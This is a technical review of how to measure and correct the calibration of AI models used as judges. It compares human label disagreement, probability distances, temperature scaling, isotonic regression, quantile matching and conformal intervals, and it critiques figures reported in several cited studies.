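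The last row shows the measure that Baan and colleagues propose instead. For each item, they add up the absolute differences between the model's probability for each label and the share of raters who chose it, then halve the total. The result is the amount of probability that would have to move between labels for the model to match the raters. Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but hardly reduced this distance, even though the researchers chose the temperature on the test data, which favors the method. It produced fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer near-perfect ones.

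To estimate the smallest realistic distance, they drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item and used the vote shares as predictions. Two such samples had almost the same distribution of errors. RoBERTa's errors reached much higher values, with or without temperature scaling. The samples' errors are slightly understated, because the 20 votes were also among the 100 used to score them.

The proposed distance has two weaknesses for graded ratings. First, it needs many raters per text. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, but that holds only if the raters' shares for each rating are the true shares. With one rater per text, the judge that matches the raters in the opening example has an expected distance of 0.54, which is worse than the 0.40 for the judge that is certain of a 5. Squaring the differences between the judge's probabilities and the raters' shares fixes this.

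Second, the distance ignores the order of the ratings. If a judge moves the raters' 10 percent from a 3 to a 1, the distance is 0.1, the same as if it had moved them to a 4. *LeWiDi-2025*, a shared task in which teams competed to predict how people disagree, therefore used the Wasserstein distance (another name for earth mover's distance) for ordered scales (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by the number of steps it moves, so it is 0.2 if the 10 percent moves to a 1 and 0.1 if it moves to a 4.

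### Keeping ECE but changing the labels

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) also argue that majority votes are the wrong target, but they keep ECE. For each item, they draw a label at random in proportion to the raters' votes. They compute ECE on these labels with 15 equal-width bins, repeat the draw 100 times and average the results. ECE then measures how closely the model's confidence matches how often raters choose its predicted label.

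The researchers' first experiment used artificial data with three clusters of points. All raters agree about the two outer clusters. In the middle one, 70 percent choose one label and 30 percent choose another. They trained a small network and then applied temperature scaling, using the majority labels for both steps.

| ECE | Before temperature scaling | After |
|---|---|---|
| Against majority labels | 3.25% | 1.11% |
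| Against labels drawn from the raters | 6.26% | 9.64% |

The correction made the probabilities match the raters' judgments less closely, even though it appeared to work. In the middle cluster, every point has the same majority label, so fitting to that label pushes the network's confidence towards 1 when only 70 percent of raters chose it.

The team then tested four data sets, with two networks on each. CIFAR-10H contains small photographs with about 51 human labels each, and ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item. The team had no individual ratings for two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, so they simulated raters. The table gives ECE against drawn labels for one network per data set. All three corrections use temperature scaling and differ only in the labels used to fit it.

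| Data set | No correction | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to one random label per item | Fitted to all the raters' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.45% | 1.51% |
| ChaosNLI | 27.79% | 10.55% | 2.82% | 3.22% |
| ISIC 2019 | 25.87% | 18.72% | 10.09% | 9.76% |
| DermaMNIST | 34.56% | 22.25% | 5.07% | 5.13% |

Fitting to majority labels was better than no correction in all eight tests, although it had done harm in the artificial example. This is probably because the real networks started out overconfident, whereas the artificial one had looked underconfident against the majority. But majority labels still left much of the error. A more flexible correction fitted to the same labels did slightly worse on ChaosNLI, at 11.55 percent, so the problem was the labels and not the correction method.

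The most useful result for a team with a small budget is that one random label per item worked as well as the full set of shares. This makes sense because the log loss on random labels differs from the log loss on the full shares only by sampling noise, and temperature scaling has just one number to estimate. The method requires assigning raters at random, because if one strict person rates everything, the correction will fit that person rather than the whole group.

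The small differences between the best corrections probably mean little. Averaging over 100 draws doesn't remove the upward bias from small bins, because each draw has its own noise. With about 1,550 ChaosNLI items in the test half, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 2 to 3 percent, which is about what the corrected models show.

Giving partial credit takes less computation and is less noisy than drawing labels. If a judge's point score is 4 and three people rated the text 4, 4 and 5, the judge gets two-thirds credit. The researcher then compares average confidence with average credit in each bin.

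Even with the right labels, ECE can't show whether a judge is less confident on the texts people disagree about. Suppose a judge's confidence is always 0.75, and everyone gives the rating it chose on half the texts, but only 50 percent of people do on the other half. Its ECE is 0, but its confidence is wrong by 0.25 on every text. Computing a distance for each text would reveal these errors, which is the strongest reason to keep Baan and colleagues' approach for data sets with enough raters.

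Estimating these shares well can take many raters. Lyu and colleagues note that shares from a limited number of ratings may differ from those of the wider population. With $m$ raters per text, the expected squared distance between even a perfect judge's probabilities and the observed shares equals the disagreement floor divided by $m$. In the opening example, that is 0.18 with three raters, 0.054 with ten and 0.005 with a hundred. As with the noise in ECE, a researcher can estimate this amount and subtract it from the average squared distance.

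### Four ways to build the oracle

When each text has several ratings, researchers can use the majority, the mean, one random rating or the whole distribution. Here is what each option gives for two texts, each rated by three people.

| Oracle | Ratings 4, 4, 5 | Ratings 3, 5, 5 | Metrics it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 | 5 | Exact-match accuracy |
| Mean | 4.33 | 4.33 | Mean calibration error, squared score error |
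| One random rater | 4 or 5 | 3 or 5 | All versions of ECE, Brier score, ranked probability score |
| Full distribution | 2/3 on 4, 1/3 on 5 | 1/3 on 3, 2/3 on 5 | Distance between distributions |

The **majority** oracle suits a project in which a panel's vote settles each case. Researchers can also use it for ECE if they ask the judge for the probability that a rating will win the vote. Its main problem is that it treats a 51 percent majority the same as a unanimous vote. It also needs a rule for ties, which are common when three raters choose among five possible ratings.

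The second text's mean human rating is 4.33. That works for mean calibration error, which compares averages, but not for exact-match accuracy, which needs a whole number. Rounding the mean to 4 makes a match possible, but no rater gave the text a 4.

Averaging ratings also lowers the floor for squared score error. In the opening example, the floor is 0.028 against one rater and 0.009 against the mean of three. A judge can therefore appear to improve only because the team hired more raters.

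Comparing the judge with one randomly chosen rater is the natural choice for probability metrics when the judge's distribution describes what one person would say. If a text has several ratings, scoring the judge against each one and averaging the scores gives the same expected Brier score with less noise.

The full-distribution oracle costs the most, but it retains the most information and is the only one that directly shows whether the judge's uncertainty matches people's disagreement about each text.

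Comparing AI judges with a majority of raters rather than a single rater can change which judge comes out best. *Beyond correlation* (2024) makes both comparisons and finds that the correlations and the ranking of judges change when the human raters are uncertain. It recommends adding the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between human and machine rating distributions, to the usual correlations.

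### Is the disagreement real or a mistake?

Matching human raters is a sensible goal only if their ratings are worth matching. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates errors, such as slips of attention, from "human label variation", where people give their best judgment and still differ. She cites earlier work that found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of its data. A question such as "Is this comment toxic?" may have no single right answer, and a majority vote then hides a real difference of opinion.

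When questions have a right answer, human mistakes can make an accurate judge look miscalibrated. Suppose people check whether summaries contain a factual error and get 10 percent of them wrong. A judge that is always right and always certain will agree with them 90 percent of the time, so its ECE will be 0.1. If it lowered its confidence to 0.9, its ECE would be 0, because its confidence would match how often people agree with it rather than how often it is right.

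*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for this case, which requires knowing how often people are wrong. In the simplest version, people are wrong 10 percent of the time whether the true answer is yes or no. If the judge's true accuracy is $a$, its agreement with people is

$$0.9a+0.1(1-a)=0.1+0.8a.$$

An observed agreement of 74 percent then implies a true accuracy of 80 percent. The formula assumes that the judge and the raters make mistakes independently, but a subtle error in a summary is likely to fool both. If they share mistakes, the correction overstates the judge's accuracy.

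Neither approach settles whose disagreement should count. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that a pool of raters may contain subgroups with different views, and that the pool's overall share of each rating may not describe any of them. If half the raters always give a certain kind of joke a 1 and the other half always give it a 5, a judge that assigns 50 percent probability to each score is calibrated to the pool but not to either group.

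### When one rater would accept several ratings

A single rater can also be undecided. They may think a reply deserves either a 4 or a 5, but the form allows only one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater picks one option, from a response set, where the rater marks every reasonable option.

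When raters must choose one label, their choices don't show which other labels they would have accepted. Suppose 40 percent of people label a comment "toxic" and 60 percent "not toxic". If 30 percent of the second group would also have accepted "toxic", then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58 percent of people find that label reasonable. A filter that removes comments when at least half of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label should remove this one, but a filter based on the forced choices would keep it. The forced choices would still split 40 to 60 if nobody in the second group would have accepted "toxic".

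The probabilities of the five ratings add up to 1 in a rating distribution, but they needn't when raters give response sets, which include every rating they would accept, because everyone might accept both a 4 and a 5. Each rating then becomes a separate yes-or-no event, such as "would this person accept a 4?", with its own ECE and binary Brier score. The agreement measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend also treats each option separately. It takes the difference between the share of people who would accept an option and the share of the judge's repeated answers that include it, squares that difference, and sums the squares across all options.

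In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, researchers used various agreement measures to choose the best judge, then checked how well it would filter content and estimate how common a property is. Judges chosen using standard measures based on forced choices sometimes performed as much as 31 percent worse than those chosen using response sets.

The judges differed greatly in how they handled indecision. In one task on the fluency of summaries, the probability that a judge would also accept the positive option after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. The researchers had no response sets from people for these tasks, so they simulated them using a range of values based on the judges' behaviour. The experiments show that standard validation can give badly wrong results if people and judges handle indecision differently, but they don't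 show how often this happens with real raters.

The most practical suggestion is to remove the indeterminacy in the instructions, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. On a five-step scale, a rule such as "if you are torn between two ratings, give the lower one" would have a similar effect. Where that isn't possible, collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items worked almost as well in the experiments as having response sets for every item. With forced choices alone, the best measure was usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from people's distribution to the judge's, which heavily penalises a judge for giving almost no probability to an option that many people chose.

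### Training a judge to predict disagreement

If human disagreement is part of the target, a developer can train a judge to predict it. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) does this by minimising the KL divergence between the judge's distribution and the human one. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to state the probability that the second of two answers is better.

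One study compared two kinds of training data with the same total number of votes. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 pairs of answers with ten votes each, and the model learned to state the share of votes as its probability. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The model stated a probability $p$ and received a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, which is one minus the binary Brier score, where $y$ is 1 if the vote went to the second answer and 0 otherwise. A second version used a reward based on log loss.

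The team reports that training reduced ECE by 4 to 45 percent. These figures match a comparison with the untrained models giving a probability without reasoning first, which is a weak baseline. The table adds stronger baselines. "Error" is the mean squared difference, over 1,000 test pairs, between the stated probability and the share of ten votes.

| Method | Gemma: ECE | Gemma: error | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: error |
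|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated probability | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.185 | 0.182 |
| Untrained, stated after reasoning | 0.087 | 0.107 | 0.169 | 0.157 |
| Untrained, temperature scaling of logits | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.153 | 0.117 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.134 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.089 |

On Gemma, temperature scaling and asking the untrained model to reason first both gave a lower ECE than all four trained versions. On Qwen, the Brier-reward model had an ECE about a third lower than temperature scaling. The Brier-reward model also had the lowest squared error on both models, though on Gemma it was only 9 percent lower than with temperature scaling.

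The squared error is probably the better guide, because the ECE seems to have the fault that Baan and colleagues describe. If the study's Brier score had averaged over the same ten votes, it would exceed the squared error by the same amount for every method, but on Gemma the difference ranges from 0.018 to 0.039. The Brier score must therefore have used some other label, most likely the majority vote, and the ECE probably did too. In that case, a judge that predicted the votes perfectly would still have had a calibration error.

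Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward did better than supervised fine-tuning on both models, and Li and colleagues conclude that many pairs with one vote each are more useful than fewer pairs with ten votes each. That fits Tao and colleagues' result with single labels. But the two groups of models differed in both training method and data, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The larger limitation is that all the votes in training and in the ECE test came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a different randomly chosen persona each time, rather than from people. The models therefore learned to predict how another model's answers vary, which may be very different from how people disagree. The study's one test against people used 1,000 pairs with three human raters each. The Brier-reward version of Gemma agreed with the human majority on 73 percent of them, compared with a previously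 published 66 percent for GPT-4, but the researchers didn't measure calibration on those pairs.

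## How well calibrated are judges, and what does recalibration change?

Studies of AI judges mostly find that they are overconfident. A correction fitted on a few hundred rated texts can remove much of the average error, but it rarely makes a judge better at telling good texts from bad. It can also fail on texts from a new system.

The evidence comes from two kinds of tests, whose results aren't directly comparable. In pairwise tests, the judge picks the better of two answers, so each verdict is right or wrong and researchers can compute ECE from the judge's confidence. In grading tests, researchers more often report how far the judge's scores are from human scores.

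### Confidence in pairwise choices

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* tests 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle mistake, so the judges are checked against a known solution rather than a human rating. The table shows six of the judges, which stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
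|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.71 |

The judges differed much more in accuracy than in confidence. When a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. For 13 of the 14 judges, that sum is between 82 and 95 percent. The ECE ranking is therefore mostly the accuracy ranking in reverse, and it gives little evidence that any of these models was less confident when it was more likely to be wrong.

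A judge that always stated a confidence of 50 percent would have a Brier score of 0.25, however often it was right. Only four of the 14 judges did better than that.

Six judges were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, and the paper doesn't explain why. This may be because it counted a verdict as wrong if it changed when the order of the two answers was swapped.

Calibration also depended on how confidence was measured. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.180 when it stated its confidence and 0.345 when confidence was the share of ten repeated runs that agreed, although its accuracy was the same. DeepSeek-R1's ECE was lower with the agreement measure, at 0.072 compared with 0.121 for stated confidence. With only 350 pairs, chance could account for much of an error as small as 0.07.

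### What the TH-Score measures

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* also proposes the TH-Score, intended for teams that accept a judge's confident verdicts and discard or check the rest. It uses only verdicts with a confidence above 90 percent or below 10 percent:

$$\text{TH-Score}=\bigl(e^{a-0.5}-1\bigr)\times c,$$

where $c$ is the percentage of verdicts in those two ranges and $a$ is the judge's accuracy on them. For DeepSeek-R1, 64.9 percent of verdicts qualified and 90.75 percent of those were right, which gives a score of 32.6. The paper prints 17.52. Its other scores are also about half of what the formula gives, and two of its tables swap the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

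A larger problem is that the formula doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. A judge that reports 100 percent confidence on every pair and is right 75 percent of the time scores 28.4. A perfectly calibrated judge that reports 75 percent every time scores 0, because none of its verdicts fall in the two ranges. The TH-Score is useful in that it reflects how many verdicts a team could accept and how accurate they would be. But it is easier to understand those figures when they are reported separately, as in "65 percent of verdicts, 91 percent of them right".

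As a remedy, the paper proposes having one model read several judges' verdicts and explanations and then make the final choice. With Qwen3 in this role, accuracy rose from 77.4 to 86.3 percent and ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064. The sum of accuracy and ECE rose slightly, from 89 to 93 percent, so ECE fell because the model was right more often, not because it was less confident. With DeepSeek-R1, both accuracy and ECE got worse.

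### Linear probes

A model's internal state may contain better evidence of uncertainty than the confidence expressed in its output. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested this with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They took these numbers from a middle layer at the last token of the judge's response and chose the weights that predicted whether the verdict was right with the lowest Brier score.

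They trained the probes on about 23,000 pairs, some labeled with a human preference and the others with an objectively correct answer. They then tested the probes on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two benchmarks not used for training. The table gives ECE for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Ten repeated runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
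| Correct answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench (new) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench (new) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

For all eight judges in the study, the probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence on human preferences but a higher one on RewardBench. RewardBench is easier, so the judges were usually right and their high stated confidence happened to match their accuracy. The probes had been trained on harder pairs, and their estimates were too low. Radharapu and colleagues call this conservative and suggest that it suits medical or legal uses, where a confident mistake can do serious harm. That may be true, but a team that sends uncertain verdicts to human reviewers would have them check many verdicts unnecessarily.

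The probes hardly improved how well confidence scores separated the judges' right verdicts from their wrong ones. On JudgeBench, a right verdict from the Llama model got a higher confidence score than a wrong one 58.1 percent of the time with the probe and 58.0 percent with stated confidence. Guessing would give 50 percent. For Qwen 32B, the figures were 71.2 percent with the probe and 69.2 percent with stated confidence.

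This suggests that much of the gain came from the labels. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of labelled verdicts but used the stated confidences without correction. Recalibrating the stated confidences on the same labels might have closed much of the gap. The probes need one run, compared with ten for the repeated-run method, but they work only if the developer has access to the model's internal state.

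### How far off are raw grades?

Subasic and colleagues tested newer judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on grades from five data sets, all using a scale from 1 to 5. They fitted seventeen corrections on 70 percent of the items and tested them on the rest. The table compares the raw scores with the results of two of these corrections. Each figure is a median over combinations of data set, judge and criterion, and the raw values are calculated from the improvements the paper reports.

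| Measure | Raw scores | Quantile matching | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Exact-match accuracy | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Quantile matching cut the absolute error by 31 percent and came first in the paper's overall ranking. It replaces each judge score with the human rating at the same position in the order:

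$$g(j)=F_H^{-1}\bigl(F_J(j)\bigr),$$

where $F_J(j)$ is the share of the judge's scores that are $j$ or lower, and $F_H^{-1}$ finds the human rating at that point. Suppose 70 percent of the judge's scores are 3 or lower. If the researchers line up the human ratings from lowest to highest and the one 70 percent of the way along is a 4, every 3 from the judge becomes a 4.

The aim is to give the judge's scores the same overall distribution as people's ratings. The earth mover's distance in the table measures in steps how far apart the two distributions still are.

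Isotonic regression works on grades much as it does on probabilities. It replaces each judge score with the average human rating of the texts that received that score. If a higher score has a lower average than the score below it, the method merges the two groups and uses their combined average.

Neither method needs many labels. Stopping after 200 rated items gave about the same error as using the whole pool. For methods fitted in one go, ten times as many labels lowered the error by only 4.3 percent.

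Correction also brought the error of some smaller judges much closer to that of larger ones. Averaged over the methods, it cut the difference in absolute error between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 by 84 percent, to 0.023 points. But for Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, the difference from GPT-5 grew from 0.082 to 0.197, perhaps partly because up to 20 percent of its outputs were unreadable. The corrections left the median rank correlation with human ratings at 0.494, so a smaller judge with nearly the same error as a larger one isn't necessarily as good at picking the better text.

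### Matching distributions is not calibration

Quantile matching doesn't use information about which human rating belongs to which text, so shuffling the human ratings among the texts wouldn't change the correction. Even a judge that scored texts at random could match the human distribution exactly after correction.

Suppose we rescale a judge's scores and the human ratings so that both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are linearly related with correlation $r$, the average human rating of texts that the judge scores $x$ is

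$$E[Y\mid X=x]=r\,x.$$

If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings, a text that the judge scores two standard deviations above average gets human ratings that are, on average, only one standard deviation above average. This is because the judge's highest scores go partly to very good texts and partly to texts it overrated. If the judge's scores and the human ratings have identical distributions, the earth mover's distance is 0 and quantile matching changes nothing, so the text keeps its score of 2. Isotonic regression would lower it to 1.

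Suppose human ratings have a variance of 1 and their correlation with the judge's scores is $r$. The expected squared error is $2(1-r)$ when the two distributions match. When $r<1$, this is larger than the error of $1-r^2$ when each score equals the average human rating of the texts that receive it. Giving every text the overall average rating has an error of 1.

| Correlation | Matched distributions | Calibrated averages | Same rating for every text |
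|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a judge whose scores have the same distribution as the human ratings does no better on squared error than one that gives every text the average human rating. The median correlation in Subasic and colleagues' experiments was almost exactly 0.5, though they used a rank correlation on a five-step scale, so this comparison is only a rough guide. They compared their corrections with the raw judge but not with a constant rating, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 0.77 to 0.53 came from using the judge's scores and how much from moving them to where most human ratings are.

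Isotonic regression had a slightly higher absolute error than quantile matching, probably because it fits averages, which minimise squared error instead.

Tied scores cause another problem for quantile matching. The judge's top score always becomes the highest human rating, so the formula can't correct a judge that gives too many 5s. In the ten-item data set, the five 5s stay at 5. The 2s become 3s, because half the judge's scores are 2 or lower and the human rating at the halfway point is 3. The mean absolute error rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Isotonic regression maps the 5s to 4.2, leaves the 2s at 2.0, and lowers the error to 0.52, though this error is measured on the same ratings used to fit it. The example is extreme because the judge used only two scores, but a large share of scores are tied on any five-step scale.

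Quantile matching makes sense for a team that needs a realistic share of each grade, for example to simulate how a class would be marked. The calibrated average is safer for decisions about individual texts.

### What isotonic regression loses

Calibrated averages vary less than human ratings. In the linear example, their standard deviation is that of the human ratings multiplied by the correlation $r$, so it is half as large when $r = 0.5$. This explains why isotonic regression increased the earth mover's distance from 0.36 to 0.40 in the comparison. A developer who searches the calibrated scores for 5s might find none, even though people gave many.

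*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, a system that uses ten judges. For each text, it predicts which judges are most likely to agree with people and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable judges. Before building the jury, the researchers tried correcting every judge with isotonic regression, separately for each data set.

They measured the result with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares how two raters order each pair of texts. The jury's tau fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for the completeness of summaries and rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for whether answers stuck to their source documents. Both changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the system, so neither is strong evidence about the jury as a whole.

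The effects on individual judges were clearer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's tau on one set of summaries fell from 0.62 to 0.54 because many of its 5s became 4s and tied with the existing 4s. On one set of source-based answers, five of the ten judges each had the same score for every text after the correction, so there was no ranking to compare.

Those five judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human scores, with tau between 0.13 and 0.32, so their calibrated averages would have been close together. Li and colleagues describe the corrected scores as whole numbers, and rounding probably caused much of the loss of order, since averages of 1.6 and 2.3 both round to 2. Keeping the decimals would have preserved the order except where isotonic regression had merged groups.

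### When the system changes

A correction fitted on one system's texts can be wrong for another system even if the judge behaves the same way on both. The judge from the start of the report passes 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. A developer might correct it using answers from a model that is right half the time. The judge passes 60 percent of these answers, and 75 percent of those it passes are right, compared with 12.5 percent of those it fails.

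The developer then uses these two percentages for a model that is right 90 percent of the time. The judge passes 84 percent of its answers, so the estimated accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 0.65, which is 25 points too low. The percentages were perfectly calibrated for the first model, but a passed answer is more likely to be right when most of a model's answers are right.

Lee and colleagues' correction avoids this by using the judge's error rates. It subtracts the pass rate for wrong answers (30 percent) from the overall pass rate (84 percent), then divides by the difference between the pass rates for right and wrong answers (90 and 30 percent), giving (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.90. This is right as long as the error rates stay the same, but they will change if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot.

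Landesberg and Narayan compared their own method, which uses calibrated scores, with the error-rate method on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. When the first answer won 30 or 70 percent of the pairs used for fitting, instead of 51 percent, their method's estimates were off by 0.14, while the error-rate method's estimates stayed within 0.007 on average. When the share of wins was the same in the fitting and evaluation pairs, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032 for the error-rate method.

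### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan's main experiment tests how well one correction carries over to several systems. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, estimates the average quality of each system's answers from a cheap judge and a few expensive labels. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, and the expensive labels came from GPT-5, not people.

Five systems answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena:

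- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt
- the same model and prompt, run again
- the same model with a different prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a system designed to give poor and confusing answers

The researchers fitted an isotonic correction on the first system's answers and applied it to all five. They also tried a version that accounts for answer length.

With raw judge scores, the 95 percent intervals for a system's average quality missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. An ordinary interval accounts for random variation in which texts are picked but not for the judge's bias, so scoring more texts narrows the interval without moving it closer to the true value.

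Correcting the scores reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. That wasn't enough to fix the intervals, which still contained the true value only 15 to 52 percent of the time if they treated the fitted correction as exact. With few labels, most of the uncertainty comes from the correction itself. The final version refits the correction in every bootstrap sample and estimates the average as

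$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(S_i)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}}\bigl(Y_i-f_{-i}(S_i)\bigr).$$

Here $S_i$ is the judge's score for text $i$, $Y_i$ is the oracle's, and $f$ is the correction. The second term is the average error that remains on the $m$ labelled texts, where $f_{-i}$ is the correction fitted without text $i$. These intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time.

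That figure leaves out the deliberately unhelpful system, for which the correction failed, giving an average that was 0.31 too high. The first system probably gave few answers that bad, and isotonic regression can't return a value below the lowest average in the data it was fitted on. The unhelpful system still ranked last, but its corrected score made it look much better than it was.

The correction also only slightly raised how often the method ranked two systems correctly, from 90.9 to 91.8 percent. Including answer length, which also helped in the Bridge study, raised this to 94.4 percent.

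Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing every new system with 50 to 200 oracle labels to test whether the average remaining error is zero. The three ordinary variants passed this audit and the unhelpful system failed. In a similar test on a coding benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's corrected scores for its own programs were 0.065 too high.

Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it, especially with few labels. If errors on individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 50 labels measures the average error only to within about 0.055. The audit also checks only the average error for each system, so it can miss errors in opposite directions that cancel out across different kinds of prompt.

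### One correction for several criteria

Pooling scores across criteria can hide errors, just as pooling them across systems can. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human scorers on 242 customer-service conversations. The ratio of the average human score to the average judge score ranged from about 0.1 to 6 across criteria.

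The table shows two of GPT-5's criteria for one group of telecom conversations. One concerns safety when the agent takes actions it can't undo, and the other concerns reaching the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors. The judge's averages follow from the published ratios. The last column adds 0.26 to both averages, the correction that makes them right overall.

| Criterion | Human average | GPT-5's average | After a pooled correction |
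|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

After the pooled correction, the overall average is exactly right, the safety score is still far too low, and the goal score is worse than before. The study doesn't measure calibration, because it compares averages rather than individual conversations and its human averages come from one annotator. But gaps this large in opposite directions rule out a shared correction.

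Subasic and colleagues found that a correction's success depended more on the data set than on the method, the judge or the number of labels. All their methods did poorly on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric, so a 3 can mean something different for each item. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each criterion. This divides the human ratings into smaller groups, but 200 per criterion should be affordable for many projects and was about as many as their methods could benefit from.

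### Rating intervals

A developer can put an interval around a judge's score instead of correcting it. Conformal prediction uses the judge's past errors to set the width of that interval. Suppose people have rated 99 texts, and the judge's 90th smallest error on them is 1.2 points. A new text that the judge scores 3.5 then gets an interval from 2.3 to 4.7. If the new text comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90 percent chance of being at most 1.2.

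Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine versions of the method with three judges. Most versions adjust the width of the interval to the probabilities the judge gives to the five ratings. The version they considered the best compromise, used with GPT-4o mini on news summaries, produced intervals with an average width of 0.68 points for factual consistency and 2.62 points for coherence. Both sets of intervals contained the average human rating over 90 percent of the time. The coherence intervals cover most of the five-step scale, so the judge's score barely narrows down how people would rate a given summary. The narrow consistency intervals don't necessarily mean the judge is good, because intervals are also narrow when people rate nearly all the texts similarly.

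On four reasoning data sets with about 200 items each, the same version's intervals contained the human rating only 84 to 86 percent of the time. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the samples were too small, but the basic guarantee holds on average for small samples too. The cause may be something else in the procedure, such as using the same texts to fit the model and to measure its errors. Moving the ends of each interval to the nearest permitted rating raised the figures to between 87 and 90 percent.

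The midpoint of the interval can also replace the judge's score. When GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of summaries, this cut its mean absolute error from 1.98 to 0.49 points. Its rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.22 to about 0.33, which is so low that giving every summary the average human rating would probably have reduced the error nearly as much.

The 90 percent guarantee is an average over all texts and doesn't apply to each system separately. Suppose 90 percent of the texts come from ordinary systems and 10 percent from one unusual system. If the intervals always contain the human rating for the ordinary systems and never do for the unusual one, overall coverage is still 90 percent. The guarantee doesn't extend to a system with no texts among those rated.
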